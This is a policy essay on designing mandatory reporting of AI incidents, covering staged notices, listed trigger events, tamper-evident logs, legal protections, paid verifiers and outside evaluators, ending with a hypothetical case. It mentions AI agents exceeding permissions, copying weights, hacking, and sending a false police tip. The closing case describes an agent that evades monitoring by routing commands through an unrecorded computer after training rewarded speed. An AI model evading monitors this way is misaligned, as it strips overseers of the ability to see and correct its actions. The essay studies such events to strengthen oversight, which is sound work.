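A report's expected benefit is $3,750 less than its cost, so the simple test rejects the duty. But officials could require reports of the first 100 events and then decide whether to continue. Those reports would lose $375,000 on average. If they show that the higher rate is correct, each of the other 900 reports is worth $30,000 more than it costs, a gain of $27 million. If they show that the lower rate is correct, officials end the duty and lose nothing more. The higher rate has a one in four chance of being correct, so the expected gain is $6.75 million, or 18 times the expected loss on the first 100 reports.

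The early reports don't have to be very reliable to be worthwhile. Even if they had only a 10% chance of revealing the higher rate when it was correct, the expected gain would be $675,000, assuming no false alarms. Officials would have to learn from how each event happened, such as how many other safeguards would have had to fail before anyone was hurt, rather than from the number of events or disasters. Even at the higher rate, 100 events would have only about a 10% chance of leading to a disaster, and everyone would hear about a disaster without a report.

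This argument is dangerous because a regulator could use it to justify asking about anything whose importance it doesn't yet understand, such as the number of people on a testing team. The regulator should at least be able to describe how the event could lead to serious harm, and what it would do differently if the reports showed a high risk.

Mandatory reporting should also stop when it is no longer worth the cost. Arnold and Llerena expect some kinds of event to become less important to report once people understand them. If officials learn nothing from the first 100 reports, the next one is again worth about $16,250, less than the $20,000 it costs.

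## How can a rule combine a threshold with full answers?

A regulator doesn't have to ask for a full $20,000 report after every event. Suppose a short notice costs $400 to write and read, and officials then ask full questions about five events in every hundred. A hundred events would cost:

- with full reports on all of them: 100 × $20,000 = $2 million
- with short notices and five full reports: 100 × $400 + 5 × $20,000 = $140,000

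The cheaper version works only if the notices tell officials enough to pick the right five.

### A short notice first

Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would let a developer report an incident before it had finished investigating. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the developer would send an initial report within seven days, or sooner if serious harm was imminent. It would give the causes and implications only as far as it knew them, and would send supplements as "additional material information" became available.

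Materiality applies again at the second stage, where the developer judges it. If a developer reported a containment failure and later learned that an engineer had warned about the fault in advance, it could decide that the warning added nothing material.

Moran's bill would partly remedy this by letting the Secretary of Commerce demand records that are "relevant or material" to whether a developer had complied with the reporting law. Because of the "or", a record need only be relevant, and American courts interpret relevance generously. The Secretary could not use this power to investigate the model's safety in general. But a developer must report the causes it knows about, so officials checking whether it had done so could ask for the engineer's warning.

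The easiest way to evade a staged rule is to write a vague first notice. "An agent exceeded its permissions" could describe an agent that opened the wrong spreadsheet or one that copied its own weights to another server. A few fixed questions, such as which systems the agent reached and who owns them, would distinguish these cases. The bill would let the Secretary add such questions.

### Naming the events

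A rule can list the events that trigger a report instead of relying on the word "material". Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, propose an immediate alert, before anyone has confirmed harm, for three kinds of event: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control. If the alert had to wait for proof of an injury, it would often come too late to prevent the injury.

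The wording of a list can still leave room for judgement. In October 2026, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents in which an AI agent breaks through its operator's controls. According to Hoefer, the guidance counts such an event even if it affects nobody outside the company, but only if the agent's uninstructed actions are "significant". One developer might apply that word to any command outside the task, and another only to break-ins.

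Companies can also evade a list by describing an event as something else. Wei and Heim recount how carmakers facing federal investigations denied that defects existed or that they concerned safety. One manufacturer later recalled its cars for the fault it had denied. An entry is harder to evade if it describes something a computer can record. "An agent connected to an address outside the test's approved list" leaves much less to argue about than "an agent escaped", although it also covers harmless connections. Gomez and Machado recommend defining such measurable substitutes in advance and trying them on real incidents, because staff can't settle a legal definition during an emergency.

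Moran's bill would let the Secretary add new kinds of event by regulation, which could take months. Until then, a novel failure would go unreported unless it fitted an existing entry.

### Logs on request

Many harmless events can go unreported if the developer keeps a record that officials can inspect. The October guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs and preserved evidence. A developer can build such a log by giving each entry a short digital fingerprint calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing an old entry then changes every fingerprint after it. If the developer sends the latest fingerprint to the regulator each week, it can't rewrite last month's log without the regulator being able to detect the change.

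The fingerprints don't reveal an event that nobody entered. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and according to Hoefer the company detected it only in late September and told the police in early October. Until September, even a log kept honestly would not have included the tip. Developers also have to pay for storage and for staff to record events, and the log does little good if officials never ask for it.

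Moran's bill would let officials obtain records but contains no duty to create or keep them. It also preserves lawyer-client privilege, so a company whose lawyers run every meeting about whether an event is reportable may be able to withhold the notes. A rule could require that, before the lawyers meet, a safety engineer log the facts and the reason for not reporting.

### Counts for small events, accounts for grave ones

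For minor events, a regulator could ask for a quarterly count by type, along with the number of agent sessions, and require written accounts only for serious ones. The counts would show trends with little reporting work. But the rule first has to define what counts as one event, or the totals won't be comparable. For example, Anthropic's model submitted 20 visa applications on a live government website, which a company could count as one event or 20.

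A developer could also hide a serious event among the minor ones. Suppose it counts 300 minor events in a quarter, ten of which it should have described in full. If officials choose 20 at random and ask for a short account of each, they have about a 50% chance of picking at least one of the ten. With 40 accounts, the chance rises to about 77%. The developer doesn't know which events officials will choose, so even a small sample makes mislabelling risky.

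### More duties for bigger companies

The July version of the FRONTIER Act made duties grow with size. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* sets out three levels:

| Developer | Test | Main duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained, or began to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Incident reports, and a public report with each new model |
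| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework, annual outside audit, reports of catastrophic risk |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation |

*Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* estimates that roughly five companies would fall in the top level. The levels spare small laboratories the cost of permanent inspection. A company couldn't avoid a higher level by splitting itself up, because the bill counts affiliates together over three years.

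A company has to pass both financial tests, so a secretive laboratory that spent $3 billion on research and sold almost nothing would stay at the lowest level, with no safety framework or audit, however capable its models were. Testing research laboratories on spending alone would close that gap. It would bring in some companies with little income, but a company that can spend $3 billion can presumably afford an auditor.

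### Letting the regulator decide

All these designs are harder to abuse if the developer supplies the facts and an official decides which are material enough to need a full account. This shifts work to the government, which needs staff who can understand the notices and act on them. The Frontier Model Forum warned in May against assuming that a reporting mandate can substitute for the ability to respond. Officials can have bad incentives too. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid seeking reports that might reflect badly on them.

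A regulator also can't judge incidents that a company doesn't disclose. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 and accused it of obstructing his investigations. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the complaint alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta puts the number of known incidents at 80. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and had engaged constructively with his office (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the dispute. If the allegation is true, the company could choose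 what officials learned even under subpoena. With a numbered log, officials would at least have known how many incidents to ask about.

### What may the government do with a confession?

A useful incident report contains admissions that worry company lawyers, such as "We found the open connection in March and didn't close it." Moran's bill is meant to make such admissions less risky. Courts and agencies could not use the report, or any message created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer that filed it. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or to bring an enforcement action against it.

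The protection covers the report but not other evidence of the event. If the engineer who found the open connection wrote a repair ticket in March, a victim's lawyer could still demand that ticket and use it in court, because it existed before the report. But the victim would have to find the ticket without using the report, and might not know it existed.

There are exceptions for responding to a risk to national security or public safety, and for enforcing the reporting law itself. The first is hard to separate from the ban on using reports to regulate. If officials read in a report that a connection was open and ordered the developer to close it, they would be preventing harm but also regulating the developer, as its lawyers would surely argue.

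The second exception may be too narrow. On a literal reading, Commerce could use a false report to fine the developer under the bill, but a prosecutor could not use the same report to prove the separate federal crime of lying to the government. Congress probably didn't intend to protect developers who lie, and adding an exception for knowingly false reports would fix this. Kolt and colleagues would pair their safe harbours with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

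Protection alone may not bring in many reports. Wei and Heim describe a protected reporting channel for American railways, modeled on aviation's, that only 23 of about 800 companies joined. It therefore makes sense to combine protection with a mandatory duty, as Moran does.

The bill gives up some deterrence in return. Wei and Heim cite research finding that identity-theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because companies feared the consequences and became more careful. If reports can't lead to consequences, that benefit may shrink. The trade seems worthwhile for near misses, because no victim needs compensation and officials mainly want to know what went wrong. After a death, making the company's own explanation unusable in court is much harder to defend.

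### Verifiers whom the developer pays

Even with all of this, officials can't know whether a developer has left out an event unless someone other than the developer checks its records. Under the July FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation could see unredacted records at any time, including the log of events the developer had decided not to report, and could disagree with those decisions.

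The bill would require the verifier to report to the Secretary only if it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, in which case it would have 72 hours to do so. A misjudged near miss would rarely meet that standard. The verifier would be a much better check on materiality judgements if it had to report any disagreement about whether an event was reportable.

The developer would also choose and pay its verifier. Verifiers would have only about five potential customers, so losing one could cost a verifier a fifth of its business, which gives it a strong reason to avoid displeasing the developer. The July bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the verifiers' independence. The government could address the problem more directly by assigning verifiers and collecting the fee itself.

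### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies gave outsiders access in late 2026, on terms that show how access can fail as a check. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and too little time. When METR (2026) evaluated an OpenAI model in June, it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff for what it published.

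Anthropic's October agreement with METR is considerably better. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing the redacted content. METR has no access to legally privileged information, so it might see an event but be unable to read the lawyers' reasons for not reporting it.

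OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Apollo's work is the most relevant to near misses because it will examine, among other claims, whether models have not tried to subvert oversight during internal use. Under the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, but it may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

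Apollo's terms are stricter about what employees say. If an engineer tells Apollo about an unreported incident, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can independently establish it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who thinks a manager has buried an incident would probably not start that conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

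Better access wouldn't solve the problem of volume. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers had six days on site at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

These are private contracts, and a company can decline to renew one. However, Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

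### One incident, from March to July

A hypothetical case shows how the parts could fit together. On 3 March 2027, a developer's coding agent is speeding up a slow internal job. It sends its commands through a second computer that the monitoring system doesn't record, and the job finishes six hours early. No one is hurt. An engineer notices the missing records on Tuesday 9 March.

The rule in force lists named events, one of which is "an agent ran commands that the monitoring system should have recorded but did not." Nobody has to decide whether the agent was deceptive or the event was material.

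| Date | Step | What the developer must provide | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Log entry, due one day after discovery | Time, model, system and control affected | Engineer, using the list |
| 16 March | First notice, due after seven days | Answers to six fixed questions | Developer reports facts only |
| 22 March | Selection | Nothing | Official chooses: count it, or ask more |
| 21 April | Full answers, due after 30 days | Cause, instructions given, timeline, repair | Official writes the questions |
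| 19 May | Update, due every four weeks | New findings, other cases, progress of repair | Official decides whether to continue |
| 2 June | Outside check | Access to the log and network records | Verifier chooses the sample |
| 14 July | Closure | Results of tests on the repair | Official, after hearing from the verifier |

The six questions in the first notice are when the event happened, which model was involved, which control failed, what the agent reached, whether it is still happening, and whether the developer has found other cases and how far back it looked. The developer replies that it has searched back to 1 March and found no other cases. For most events, the official would just add one to a count. She selects this one because another developer reported an unrecorded computer in February, which this developer has no way of knowing.

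On 5 April the engineer finds that an older version of the agent used the same route on eleven days in January. The company's lawyer decides that nobody needs to tell the regulator. He thinks the January sessions belong to an incident the company has already reported, and that they add nothing material because the company has closed the route. The sessions matter, though, because they show that the March version of the agent didn't introduce the problem. Under a rule that asked only for "additional material information", the inquiry could therefore go wrong without anyone lying.

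The update due on 19 May includes a fixed question about how many other cases the developer has found and what period it has searched. An honest answer would reveal the January sessions. The developer writes "none since 1 March", which is true but leaves out everything the engineer found.

The verifier then compares the monitoring records with the data centre's own traffic records, which a different team keeps. Engineers have to explain each mismatch by hand, so the verifier picks only ten of the 68 days between 1 January and 9 March. The sample has about an 85% chance of including at least one of the eleven January days. It includes two of them, and the verifier tells the official on 2 June.

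She asks for the engineer's messages from April. A limit like the one in Moran's bill wouldn't protect them because they are ordinary work records, and even if it did, she may still use them to enforce the reporting law. Under the bill's penalty of up to $2 million a day, the developer could owe up to $28 million for the 14 days since the misleading update, though its good faith would count in setting the amount.

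The January sessions also lead the developer to change its repair. It had planned to go back to the older version of the agent, but finds that this would have achieved nothing, because training had rewarded both versions for finishing quickly and had never penalised them for leaving the monitored system. It retrains the agent and blocks commands from any computer that the monitor can't see. The verifier repeats the original task 200 times and finds no unrecorded commands. On 14 July the official closes the case and asks the other developers whether their agents can reach computers that their monitors don't record.
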